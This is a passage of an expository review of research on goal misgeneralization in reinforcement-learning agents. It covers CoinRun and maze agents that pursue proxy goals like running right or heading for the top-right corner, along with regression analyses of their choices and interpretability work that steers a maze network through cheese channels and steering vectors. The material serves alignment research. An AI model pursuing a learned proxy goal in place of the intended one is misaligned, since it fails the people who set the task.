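They then measured what PPO agents learn in Procgen games when the policy and value function have entirely separate networks. Compared with a shared network, the policy's features carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the value function's carried 35% more. They also measured how much information the features from two consecutive moments carried about the action taken between them. The policy's features carried 23% more than the shared network's, and the value function's carried 48% less.

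This is indirect evidence about the CoinRun agent, because its policy and value function shared most of their visual processing. Sharing would limit how far the two could specialize, but they could still disagree because each has its own layers for weighing the shared features. For example, one could respond strongly to the wall while the other hardly responded at all.

A correct value function would not guarantee a correct policy. During training, the value function affects the CoinRun agent's policy through its predictions, which go into the advantage estimates, and through its own training, which changes the shared convolutional network that supplies the policy's features. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin and the wall are in the same place, so a value function that tracks the coin and one that tracks the wall could make identical predictions in every scene the agent encounters. The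 advantage estimates would then be identical too, and would not favour going for the coin over running right. The value function that tracks the coin might leave the shared network with better features for detecting coins, but the policy's own layers could still ignore them.

The value function also cannot correct the policy afterwards, because it does not choose the moves. Langosco and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could misgeneralize its goal even with a correct value function, but their experiment is not an example, since the value function they examined had learned a proxy too. Checking what a value function responds to is therefore not enough to establish what the agent will do.

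### Whether "goal" is the right word

Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for behaviour that looks directed at an outcome, so an agent can misgeneralize its goal in their sense without planning anything. The term can therefore apply to the CoinRun policy even if it has only learned to keep running right. They state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a network learns its own internal process that searches for ways to achieve some objective.

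"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives a formal definition that is meant to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from rule-following. It compares two explanations of a path: that an "agent" is pursuing a goal, or that a "device" is following a rule. The result depends on which goals and rules are allowed as candidates.

In the grid test, every accessible square was a possible goal, and all goals had equal weight. For each goal, the researchers assumed a character that heads for that square but moves at random with probability ε, and they averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. The device made the same kind of random moves, but it could observe only the type of cell directly ahead in the direction of its last move (empty, wall, start or goal).

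A device this limited is unlikely to produce a direct route to a distant square, so the constructed paths to the goal's old position were millions of times more probable under the agent explanation. The device explanation fit better only for the capability failures, which were mostly random steps.

CoinRun would be a harder case than the grid. "Run right, and jump if something is in the way" is a fixed rule from what lies ahead to a move, like the devices in the grid, and it might predict the agent's path about as well as the goal of getting as far right as possible. Whether the agent had a goal could then depend on how detailed a device's rule can be under the definition.

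Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing sensible weights for the candidate goals is generally hard. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system of several agents does not fit it naturally.

A simpler check is to score the agent on the proxy goal as well as the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this and never uses the proxy score for training. If an agent scores poorly on the intended goal but well on the proxy, incompetence is a poor explanation for the failure. Researchers must have guessed the proxy to use this check, but they don't need a theory of agency.

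If a policy is simple enough, one can read its rule directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision-tree policy on a small grid where the goal was always in the top-right corner. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general goal, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava in its way was moved. The study presents this as goal misgeneralization, but in the terms used here, getting stuck before reaching either goal is a capability failure. Researchers can therefore read a policy in full and still disagree about how to classify its mistakes.

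In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) treat goals as measurable preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in 8×8 mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

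If an agent has coherent preferences, a single score for each object should be enough to predict its choices. The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score(A) − score(B)))),

so a score difference of 2 means that the agent chooses A about 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the data and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training had required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects.

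For agents like these, the word "goal" is useful because it helps us predict their behaviour in new situations, whatever the network does internally. The same standard suits the CoinRun agent fairly well. If its goal is "go right", we would correctly expect it to pass coins in new levels and run through a permeable wall. Neither "reach the coin" nor "reach the wall" predicts both behaviours. But Brown and Young tested choices between visible objects, not between an object and a direction, so their result does not show that a directional goal would be equally coherent.

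They also found that agents trained on a second target continued to value features of the first, even when the second target lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, agents valued the new target's other feature less than they would have without the overlap. Something similar could happen to a CoinRun agent that learns to run to the right before it encounters a moved coin. Running to the right would still earn the reward in most levels, which might slow the agent in learning to respond to the coin.

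## Maze agents trained with cheese near the top-right corner

Some maze agents' goals are harder to name than the CoinRun agent's, because the same agent goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. How often it does each depends on where the cheese was during training.

Langosco and colleagues began with an agent trained with cheese only in the corner tile. It ignored cheese placed elsewhere, as did agents trained from other random seeds. The researchers give the success rate in random test mazes only as a point on a plot, and that rate would include mazes where the cheese happened to lie on the mouse's route to the corner.

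The game pads smaller mazes with walls to fill the same frame, so the corner's position in the picture varies, and the agent has to work out where the maze ends to find it. The yellow cheese marked the correct tile in every training maze, so the agent could have learned to follow it, but it evidently did not. It is therefore less clear than in CoinRun that the proxy goal was the simpler one to learn.

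### Letting the cheese move within a corner region

Langosco and colleagues then enlarged the goal region, up to 16×16 tiles. Agents trained with larger regions earned more reward in test mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising because the corner is an imperfect guide once the cheese can be elsewhere.

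In the small example maze below, # is a wall, M is the mouse's starting tile and X is the top-right corner. With a 5×5 goal region, the cheese can be on X or on any tile marked o. D and T become relevant later.

```
T . . # o o o # X
. # . # o # # # o
. # . # o o o o o
. # # # o # o # #
. # . . o # o o o
. # . # # # # # #
D . . # . # . . .
. # . # . # # # .
M # . . . . . . .
```

The cheese has 17 possible places in the 5×5 region. If all are equally likely, it is away from the corner 16 times out of 17, or about 94% of the time, far more often than the CoinRun experiment with 2% randomization moved the coin.

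A mouse that walked to X and stayed there would collect the cheese in 9 of the 17 cases, because its route crosses eight of the tiles marked o. It would lose nearly half the reward, so training would discourage this rule. A mouse that instead walked to X first and then went to any cheese it had missed would get the cheese every time and take only a few extra steps. In the worst case, with the cheese on the o closest to X in the top row, it would need 26 steps instead of 14, which would reduce the discounted reward from 9.86 to 9.74.

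The mouse can avoid this small loss by turning towards the cheese once it is inside the region. It can ignore the cheese until then, because the routes to all 17 tiles begin with the same eight steps. Those steps pass two junctions, one at D and one two tiles to the right of D, and the correct turn at each is the same wherever the cheese is. An agent can therefore earn full reward in this maze by heading for the top right and responding to cheese only when it gets there.

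The rule fails when the cheese is at T, because the direct route then goes up at D, where every training route went right. A mouse that goes to the corner first could still come back for the cheese and collect a reward worth about 9.65, since reaching the corner does not end the episode. An agent that stays near the corner has therefore learned something narrower than "go to the corner, then to the cheese wherever it is".

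The region covered the smallest training mazes completely. Maze sizes are odd numbers from 3 to 25, so if all sizes are equally common, a 5×5 region lets the cheese appear anywhere in about a sixth of the mazes (those of 3×3 and 5×5 tiles). In mazes this small, going by way of the corner adds only a few steps. These levels therefore do little to train the agent out of heading for the corner, even though the cheese's position is completely random.

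Langosco and colleagues also plot the results for the other regions, but give no figures for them in the text. In a discussion under *Behavioral Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent*, a 2023 forum post by Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, a commenter predicted that the agent trained with a 15×15 region would get the cheese in more than 95% of test mazes. Turner replied with the plot and called this a nice prediction. He had also found a few recordings in which that agent missed the cheese and, as far as he remembered, went up and to the right.

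A score above 95% would show little about how the agent handles unfamiliar cheese positions, as the commenter acknowledged. A 15×15 region covers the whole maze in seven of the twelve maze sizes. Enlarging the region also both lets the cheese lie farther from the corner and leaves fewer test positions that are new to the agent.

The commenter suggested keeping the number of possible cheese positions at 25 or fewer but scattering them across the whole maze. Turner thought this had a good chance of producing an agent attracted to cheese from much farther away. Neither reported running the experiment, which would have separated the effect of having more positions from that of spreading them out.

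### What the agent does where the routes part

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of these agents' choices. They recorded whether the agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 region reached the cheese in mazes where it could be anywhere.

In many random mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the agent's path doesn't show which it prefers. The team looked for mazes with a decision square, the tile where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. In the drawing, D is the decision square when the cheese is at T. Because the mazes have no loops, a computer can find this square without anyone having to judge what the mouse is trying to do.

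The team drew 10,000 mazes at random and ran the agent once in each. They discarded mazes with no decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, where the agent had already encountered cheese in training and where the cheese would probably be only a few steps from the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes. Its success rate over all random mazes is probably higher, because the discarded mazes included many easy cases.

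The remaining 28.6% covers all runs in which the agent missed the cheese, whether or not it reached the corner. Mini and colleagues note that in some mazes the agent reaches neither the cheese nor the corner, and in one of their examples it stops on the right-hand side, well short of the corner. Such a run might be a capability failure, or the agent might be pursuing another proxy, such as going right.

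### Predicting the choice from three distances

To test whether the maze influences the outcome, the team used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. They began with eleven features. Ten were distances between landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the corner, measured in a straight line or in steps along the maze. The eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left of the picture.

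They kept three distances. The fitted model is

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c))),

where a is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, b is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and c is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The three weights are negative, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was greater and the other two stayed the same.

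The distances cannot be in tiles, because at −1.405 per tile the model would give almost no chance of reaching cheese ten tiles from the corner. If each distance is instead measured in standard deviations from its average, the model gives a 79% chance of success when all three are average and a 49% chance when the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the weights and treat their signs as better evidence.

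The team fitted the model to 80% of the mazes and tested it on the other 20%, using ten random splits. It predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of the test mazes on average, whereas always predicting "reaches the cheese" would be right in 71.4%. The table shows how well the model did with each distance alone and with each one left out.

| Distance | Accuracy with this distance alone | Accuracy with only the other two |
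| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese to corner, straight line (a) | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps (b) | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line (c) | 76.1% | 81.7% |

Predicting from the three distances eliminates nearly two-fifths of the errors that the simple guess would make. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the policy picks each move at random, according to the probabilities it gives the possible moves. The same agent could therefore reach the cheese in one run through a maze and miss it in the next.

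The cheese's distance from the corner is the strongest predictor of the agent's success. In a comment, Monte MacDiarmid, a team member who posts as monte m, plotted the agent's success against the cheese's position relative to the corner. The agent always succeeded when the cheese was inside the 5×5 region. Outside it, success clearly depended on the cheese's position, but the relationship was not linear.

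He also pointed out that cheese can be far from the corner only in large mazes. Distance from the corner may therefore partly reflect maze size. Larger mazes can have longer routes and more junctions, so an agent might fail in them more often even if it were not drawn to the corner. The eleven features did not include maze size.

### Why the straight-line distance matters

If an agent simply traded off two rewards, the number of steps to the cheese would affect its choice because of discounting. At the same walking distance, how close the cheese looks in the image should make no difference. Discounting is weak in these experiments, so 20 extra steps lower the value of the cheese by only about 2%. That loss would change the agent's choice only if the agent valued the cheese and the corner almost equally.

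In the fitted model, however, cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted the agent more, even after accounting for the number of steps to it. Mini and colleagues infer that the agent pursues cheese more when it is visually close. This is plausible for a network that processes an image, but the network could also be worse at finding routes to cheese that is far away in the image.

The straight-line and walking distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects difficult to separate. With features this strongly correlated, a regression can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy, and may give one of them the wrong sign.

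Statisticians measure this problem with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict. A correlation of 0.886 gives a factor of about 4.65, and values above 4 are a warning sign. Grietzer and Turner report 4.64 and 4.66 for these two features. The factor for the cheese's distance from the corner is only 1.05, so that feature's weight is much easier to interpret.

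The team checked the signs in several ways. Six of the original eleven features had each beaten the simple guess on their own. When the team used all six together on 2,000 random splits of the data, only the three chosen distances kept the same sign throughout. They also fitted models to 200 random subsets of the features. Mini and colleagues report that the three distances never changed sign in this check, although Grietzer and Turner mention a few changes for the distance from the cheese to the corner.

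The paper also prints the weight for straight-line distance to the cheese as +0.523 in the six-feature model. The forum post gives −0.523 for the same model, and the paper's text fits the negative number, so the plus sign is probably a misprint.

In a second batch of 10,000 runs, the signs and ranking of the features were much the same as before, but leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not reduce accuracy. Grietzer and Turner call this their biggest source of doubt about that distance. Mini and colleagues say only that their conclusions held on the second set of mazes.

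Editing mazes by hand gave more direct evidence about cause and effect. When the team lengthened the walk from the decision square to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the agent became less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the probability that its first move was towards the cheese. Its rate of reaching the cheese would have fallen even if its preference had not changed, because a longer walk gives it more chances to stray.

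Grietzer and Turner also made many informal edits to the cheese's distance from the corner and found the expected effect. The straight-line distance from the decision square was harder to edit, and the results were mixed. They report strong evidence that the walking distance and the cheese's distance from the corner influence the mouse, but only weak evidence that the cheese attracts the mouse by being visually near it.

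### Agents trained with other regions

Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for agents trained with each region from 3×3 to 15×15, using about 550 mazes per agent. For all thirteen agents, fewer successes were associated with cheese that was farther from the corner and with a longer walk from the decision square to the cheese. The weight on the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was negative for nine agents, zero for three and positive for one.

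These smaller samples give rough estimates. For the 5×5 agent, the straight-line distance from the decision square has a weight of −0.516 in the larger sample and −0.745 in the smaller one. The weights also don't show which agent relies more on the corner overall, because a large weight means failures are concentrated in mazes with distant cheese, but those failures may be rare.

The agents trained with 1×1 and 2×2 regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 area, so the team left them out. The maze layout may explain why a 2×2 region made so little difference. Walls take up tiles too, so a 2×2 region contains only the corner and the one or two passages next to it, and the rest is wall. If the corner has one entrance, a mouse going there crosses every tile where the cheese could be. If it has two, the cheese may be in the entrance the mouse didn't use, but it is then only one step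 from the corner.

A 3×3 region is the smallest that includes other cells of the maze, some of which may lie on separate branches. The agent then sometimes has to turn towards the cheese to get the reward. This would explain why attraction to distant cheese appears in agents trained with regions of 3×3 and above, though the team did not test the explanation.

### One wrong goal or several

Langosco and colleagues describe the maze failure as the agent trying to reach the corner instead of pursuing the intended goal. This description fits the fixed-corner agent well.

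"Go to the top-right corner" is too simple a description of the 5×5 agent's behavior. At a decision square, an agent that pursued only the corner would turn away from the cheese, apart from an occasional stray move, but the 5×5 agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes with a decision square. "Go to the top-right region, then find the cheese" doesn't fit either, because the agent often left the route to the corner for cheese well outside that region.

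Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues several goals and that features of the maze influence which one it follows. Grietzer and Turner connect this to shard theory, the idea that training builds many separate tendencies, each with more influence in situations like those where it earned reward. When the agent clearly headed for cheese in training, the cheese was close to both the agent and the corner. On this theory, the agent should be more strongly drawn to cheese in new mazes when the cheese is near the agent or near the corner.

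The regression results broadly match that expectation. However, Grietzer and Turner formed their hypotheses partly by watching recordings of the agent, so the regression is not a fully independent test of the theory.

Another way to test which proxies an agent has come to value, suggested in an online forum discussion, is to place two proxies so that pursuing one means a detour from the other, then move one closer and see whether the agent changes its choice. An agent will never go out of its way for a proxy it doesn't value, so if it will make a detour for either one, it must value both.

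The mazes with decision squares come close to this test. The 5×5 agent leaves the route to the corner to get the cheese in some mazes but not in others. A longer walk to the cheese makes the agent less likely to choose it. These results are good evidence that both the cheese and something about the top right influence its route. The fixed-corner agent appears not to detour for cheese.

Both influences could come from a single goal. Grietzer and Turner describe a scoring rule that might produce much the same behaviour. The agent would value being near the corner at every step, assign a fixed value to the cheese, and discount later rewards. It would not take into account that reaching the cheese ends the episode. They doubt that such a rule would predict individual choices well but say it deserves a fair test.

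When Grietzer and Turner added the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region, along with another distance, accuracy rose to 84.5%. The weight on the distance to the region was positive, so the agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the region was farther away. This would fit a trade-off between the cheese and the corner, with the corner less attractive when it is distant. Grietzer and Turner set the feature aside, regarding the result as a statistical artefact because weights like this one often change sign when other features are added. The distances are too closely related for the regression alone to distinguish between the two explanations.

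Another possibility is that the agent has limited skill. It might be attracted to cheese anywhere in the maze but find routes only to nearby cheese, and go to the top right when it can't find one. A commenter on the forum post argued that the network was too weak to support broad conclusions about more capable agents, and offered an even bet that DreamerV3, an algorithm that also learns a model of its environment, would produce an agent that got the cheese in over 90% of test mazes. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that result. Neither reported running the test.

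Turner replied that the network was strong enough for the task, since it got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and a network with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to do so. But the cheese in training was always near the corner, so this success does not show that the agent could find its way to cheese elsewhere. The cases in which the agent navigates competently but passes a nearby turning to the cheese are better evidence that a lack of skill does not fully explain its failures.

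The agent's behavior can be predicted with 82.4% accuracy, so it is unlikely to be choosing between the cheese and the corner by a fair coin toss in every maze. But we can't tell from this accuracy whether the agent has several competing goals, one scoring rule with two terms, or a single goal combined with weaker skill over long distances, because each could make the result depend on distance.

The regression also uses only one outcome per maze. Grietzer and Turner point out that this cannot show whether the agent's priorities stay the same as it moves. The agent might prefer the corner when it is at the decision square but prefer the cheese when it is on a tile closer to the cheese. Testing this requires observing the agent's choices from many tiles in the same maze.

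Changing the network can provide more direct evidence than comparing mazes. Mini and colleagues found channels that track the cheese and redirected the mouse by editing them. *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze Solving Policy*, a later forum post on the same network, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer seem to indicate a direction to move. Those directions lead to the cheese when it is in the top-right 5×5 region, but often to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere.

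### When moving the goal does not help

Moving the cheese away from the corner can show which of the two the agent pursues, but moving an object does not show which of its properties the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line placed at a random position in every maze. When they offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

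In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in simplified 5×5 mazes. They traced much of this apparent preference for colour over shape to the colour channel each agent had learned to use to detect its target. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. When agents had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many went for the line and others for the gem, although their training runs differed only in the random seed.

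## Finding and steering the cheese signal inside the maze network

The agent trained with a 5×5 goal region misses the cheese in 28.6% of the mazes where it has to choose between the cheese and the corner. Its network might fail to detect cheese in unfamiliar places, or it might detect the cheese everywhere while something else determines the move. Both would produce the same behavior, so Mini and colleagues looked for activations that depend on the cheese's position and changed them to see whether the agent moved differently.

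### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, arranged in three blocks. Each block halves the width and height of its input, starting from the 64×64 picture. The team studied the network's state partway through the second block, after the eighth convolutional layer. At that point the network has converted the picture into 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers called activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. The later layers don't receive the picture, so all their information about the maze comes from these activations.

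Each grid keeps the layout of the picture, so cheese on the left of the maze affects numbers on the left of the grid. The match is not exact because the game's 25×25 tiles map onto 16×16 activations, so each activation covers about one and a half tiles in each direction. Each pixel also affects only nearby activations. Mini and colleagues calculate in a footnote to their forum post that cheese in the top-left corner of the picture can affect at most 25 of a channel's 256 activations at this depth, and cheese in the middle at most 100.

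The team chose the layer informally. Turner explains in a second forum post from March 2023 that they tried an early version of one edit at every available layer and kept the one where the result looked interesting. Grietzer then looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it.

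They found eleven channels out of 128 that behaved like this: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They judged this by eye, with no numerical criterion, so they could easily have missed a channel that reflects the cheese's position less visibly.

A channel can track the cheese without affecting the mouse's moves. The CoinRun network had a pattern that responded to coins, but its agent still ran past them. The team therefore had to alter the activations of the cheese channels to find out whether the maze agent uses them.

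### Replacing the cheese signal with another maze's

The first test is called resampling, and it replaces part of the network's state in one maze with the corresponding part from another. It works as follows:

1. Take a maze A, and generate a maze B with different walls but with the cheese in the same place.
2. Run the network on maze B and record the eleven channels, which hold 11 × 256 = 2,816 activations.
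3. Run the network on maze A. At the chosen layer, overwrite the eleven channels with the values from maze B and leave the other 117 channels alone.
4. Let the network finish its computation, and compare its action probabilities with those from an ordinary run on maze A.

If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should not change the mouse's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is somewhere else in maze B, the mouse in maze A should behave as if its own cheese were there.

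The team applied both versions to 200 mazes and checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the replacement values came from a maze with cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The cheese's location therefore accounts for much of the channels' influence. Mini and colleagues conclude from the 11% that the channels also affect behaviour weakly through something other than the cheese. Some of those changes may have occurred where two actions were almost equally likely, so that a tiny disturbance was enough to swap them.

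The 40% is harder to judge because even a perfect replacement of the cheese signal would often leave the action unchanged. The new location may lie down the same branch, or the mouse may have been heading for the corner anyway. The best comparison would be how often the action changes when the cheese itself moves.

The effect also depended on the new location. In the examples the team shows, the mouse usually went to the new location when the substituted values came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, but mostly went to the top right when they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent treated the substituted signal much as it treats real cheese, which it often ignores when the cheese is far from the top-right corner.

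A broader version of the test gave weaker results. In each of 30 mazes, the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square instead of measuring it only at the decision square. As a control, they repeated the procedure with eleven channels picked at random from the rest.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
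| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the random channels had about the same effect whether the cheese was in the same place or a different one, while the cheese channels had a larger effect when it was in a different place. However, the cheese channels also had a larger effect than the random channels when the cheese was in the same place. If they carried only the cheese's location, that effect should be close to zero.

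Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are somewhat weaker than their hypothesis would predict. They suggest that they may have picked channels that affect the mouse's moves more than most, whatever information those channels carry. A small comparison in their forum post fits this explanation. Replacing channel 55 alone changed the action probabilities by 0.18% when the cheese was in the same place and by 0.31% when it was elsewhere. For channel 52, which they picked at random, both figures were 0.06%.

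Averaging over every square also hides the changes that matter most. A maze has many more corridor squares than junctions, and in a corridor the mouse has only one sensible way to go. A large change at one junction can therefore send the mouse to a different destination while barely affecting the average. A reader of the forum post suggested weighting each square by how much time the mouse would spend there. The result at the decision square avoids much of this problem, so it is better evidence than the average.

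### Moving the mouse with one activation

The team then inserted a false cheese signal into the network without further training. They set one of 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 and let the network finish its computation as usual. In many mazes, the mouse headed for the location corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese.

The value of +5.5 is much higher than anything channel 55 normally produces. Real cheese gives values of around 0.6. The team tried different strengths on one maze and chose the larger value because it worked better.

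The edit sometimes failed because the mouse ignored the artificial signal, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. When a reader asked for success rates in the largest mazes, the team had not measured them but guessed about 50% for sending the mouse to the top left and 14% for the bottom right, using about eleven edited activations.

For the paper, they measured how far the edits could redirect the mouse using the normalized path probability. The measure takes the probabilities that the policy gives to the correct action at each of the t steps along the only direct route from the start to a square, multiplies them and takes the t-th root:

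P = ( π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁) )^(1/t)

Suppose a square is three steps away, and the policy gives the correct action a probability of 0.9 at the first step, 0.8 at the second and 0.3 at the third. The product is 0.216, so the mouse has a 21.6% chance of walking straight there. The normalized path probability is the cube root of this product, 0.6. Taking the root makes routes of different lengths comparable, because a route whose correct actions each have a probability of 0.6 scores 0.6 at any length.

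The team removed the cheese from 100 mazes and aimed the edit at each open square in turn. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Raising one activation by a smaller amount, +1.0, in each of the eleven channels gave 0.695.

These scores are not success rates. If every step of a 20-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of walking it without a wrong action or pause. At 0.695, the chance would be about 1 in 1,450. These odds understate how often the mouse would arrive, because it could still get there after a detour.

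The score can also be high when the mouse fails. On a 13-step route, for example, the policy might give the correct action a probability of 0.95 at twelve steps and only 0.05 at one junction. The score would be 0.76, above both averages, but the mouse would take the wrong turn almost every time. An average over all squares mostly reflects how well the mouse follows corridors, so it doesn't measure how often an edit changed the mouse's choice at a junction.

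Mini and colleagues report that the edit raised the score relative to the unedited network, however far the target was from the route to the top-right corner. The score fell as the target got farther from that route. The mouse therefore still tended to head for the top right, and the edit had to overcome this tendency when the target lay in another direction.

The scores were also lower in larger mazes. This seems to conflict with Turner's earlier remark that the agent was harder to redirect in small mazes, but he may have been describing how much an edit changes the agent's behavior, not how high the scores are. In a small maze, every square is close to the route to the corner, so the scores are high even without an edit, and an edit can't add much.

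Moving the real cheese to a square drew the mouse there more strongly than any of the edits did. The team infers that the network has other ways of seeking cheese besides the eleven channels. This is likely, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Real cheese produces a patch of moderate values in each channel, whereas the edit produces one extreme value, so the edit may be weaker partly because it imitates real cheese poorly. A better test would copy the full pattern of the eleven channels from a maze with cheese at the target square and compare its effect with that of moving the cheese there.

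### Subtracting the cheese vector

A steering vector changes the whole layer at once. To make their cheese vector, the team ran the network twice on the same maze, once with the cheese and once without it, with the mouse at its starting square both times. If A stands for the layer's 32,768 activations, then

v_cheese = A(maze with cheese, mouse at start) − A(maze without cheese, mouse at start).

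As the mouse moves through the maze, the edit adds a multiple α of this fixed vector at every step:

A′ = A(maze with cheese, mouse where it is now) + α · v_cheese.

The team subtracted the cheese vector (α = −1) at the decision squares of 100 mazes. According to their forum post, the median probability of the action leading to the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse mostly turned towards the top right instead, and other actions, such as standing still or turning back, were about as likely as before. Adding random numbers of similar size left the mouse without a coherent route. The cheese vector therefore affects the agent's choice of destination without damaging its ability to navigate.

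Adding the vector with α = +1 had no noticeable effect on the probability that the agent went for the cheese. This counts against the idea that the vector measures how much the agent "wants" cheese, since adding it should then have raised that probability.

Grietzer proposed that the vector instead carries the information that there is cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, while adding it would only repeat information the network already has. In two of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two tiles of its position in the original maze. If the vector represented a general desire for cheese, its effect should not depend on where the cheese is.

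The network's structure gives another reason to expect this result. At the starting square, subtracting the vector leaves exactly the activations the network would have had without the cheese. The team points out that this is no longer guaranteed once the mouse moves, because the vector stays the same while the picture changes. But each activation depends on only part of the picture. If that part includes neither the mouse's old position nor its new one, the move doesn't change the activation, and the subtraction still removes the cheese's effect exactly. The subtraction can be inexact only for activations that both the mouse and the cheese affect. The team's example of a mismatch between subtracting the vector and removing the cheese is a 5×5 maze, where the mouse and the cheese are always close together.

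One reader of the forum post similarly argued that subtracting the cheese at the first layer would erase it from the picture, and that the same should hold in later layers as long as the network is still mainly decoding the image. The reader suggested trying the subtraction at every layer, reasoning that the layer where it stopped working would show where the agent begins to plan its moves. The team had already tried every layer when choosing which one to use, but published no comparison.

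### Adding the top-right vector

Turner wanted to know whether the method worked for anything besides cheese. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was more strongly drawn to the top right when an open path led all the way to the extreme corner of the maze. Turner therefore edited a maze to include such a path and subtracted the activations for the original:

v_corner = A(maze with a path to the extreme corner, mouse at start) − A(original maze, mouse at start).

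The formula in the paper's main text reverses the two terms and also removes the cheese from the edited maze. The paper's appendix and Turner's post both give the order used here, so the main text probably contains a mistake.

In the 100 test mazes, adding this vector made the agent more likely to turn towards the top-right corner at the decision square. In one maze, the agent normally stopped on the right-hand side, well short of the corner, but with the vector added it reached the corner. Subtracting the vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, which surprised the team.

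Turner tried several multiples of the vector in the same maze and found that the strength of the edit mattered less than one might expect. Half the vector had a minor effect, and the full vector had a strong one. Five or ten times the vector mostly affected the right-most column, where the mouse became more likely to go up. At twenty times, the mouse began to favour moving down or left.

The vector often worked in other mazes too. The vector from one large maze sent the mouse to the top-right corner in a second maze. In a third, the mouse tended to go up and then right but didn't quite reach the corner. A vector from a 3×3 maze drew the mouse towards the centre of a large maze. The padding around a 3×3 maze puts its top-right corner near the middle of the picture, so this vector seems to represent a place in the picture rather than the general idea of a top-right corner.

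If so, both vectors could work by changing what the network registers at a particular place, which would explain why each works in only one direction. An edit can hide the cheese, but signalling it again would add nothing because the cheese is already in the maze. The original maze has no path to the extreme corner, so adding the top-right vector can make the network respond as if there were one, while subtracting it would remove nothing. Turner wrote that he did not know why subtracting the top-right vector failed, and the team did not test this explanation.

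The explanation doesn't cover every result. In the agent trained with a 6×6 goal region, adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in the maze Turner tried. That network's response to the cheese may not have been at its maximum. In the 5×5 agent, setting channel 55 well above its natural value also drew the mouse more strongly, although that single channel had to make up for ten that the edit left unchanged.

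The two vectors can also be combined. When the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The team had thought the edits might interfere with each other. If each vector mainly affects its own part of the grid, there is little reason to expect interference unless the cheese is near the corner. The evidence for combining them comes from individual mazes, and in an appendix heading the team claims only that the vectors "sometimes" do not interfere.

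### Channels that indicate a direction

The network runs fifteen convolutional layers before it selects a move, and the eleven cheese channels are in the middle of the network. A July 2023 follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, examined the last convolutional layer, where many channels appear to indicate which way to go.

To find these channels, the study compared two mazes that differed by one piece of wall. The mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in the first maze and right in the second. Channel 121's activations summed to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second.

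The next step was to collect 25×25 mazes in which the mouse stood at the decision square and this sum was above 30. The cheese was in the familiar 5×5 region in 1,000 of these mazes and elsewhere in the other 1,000. The table shows the mouse's most likely move in each group.

| Likeliest move | Cheese in the 5×5 region | Cheese elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up, towards the cheese | 99.5% | 34.7% |
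| Up, towards the corner | 0.2% | 60.4% |
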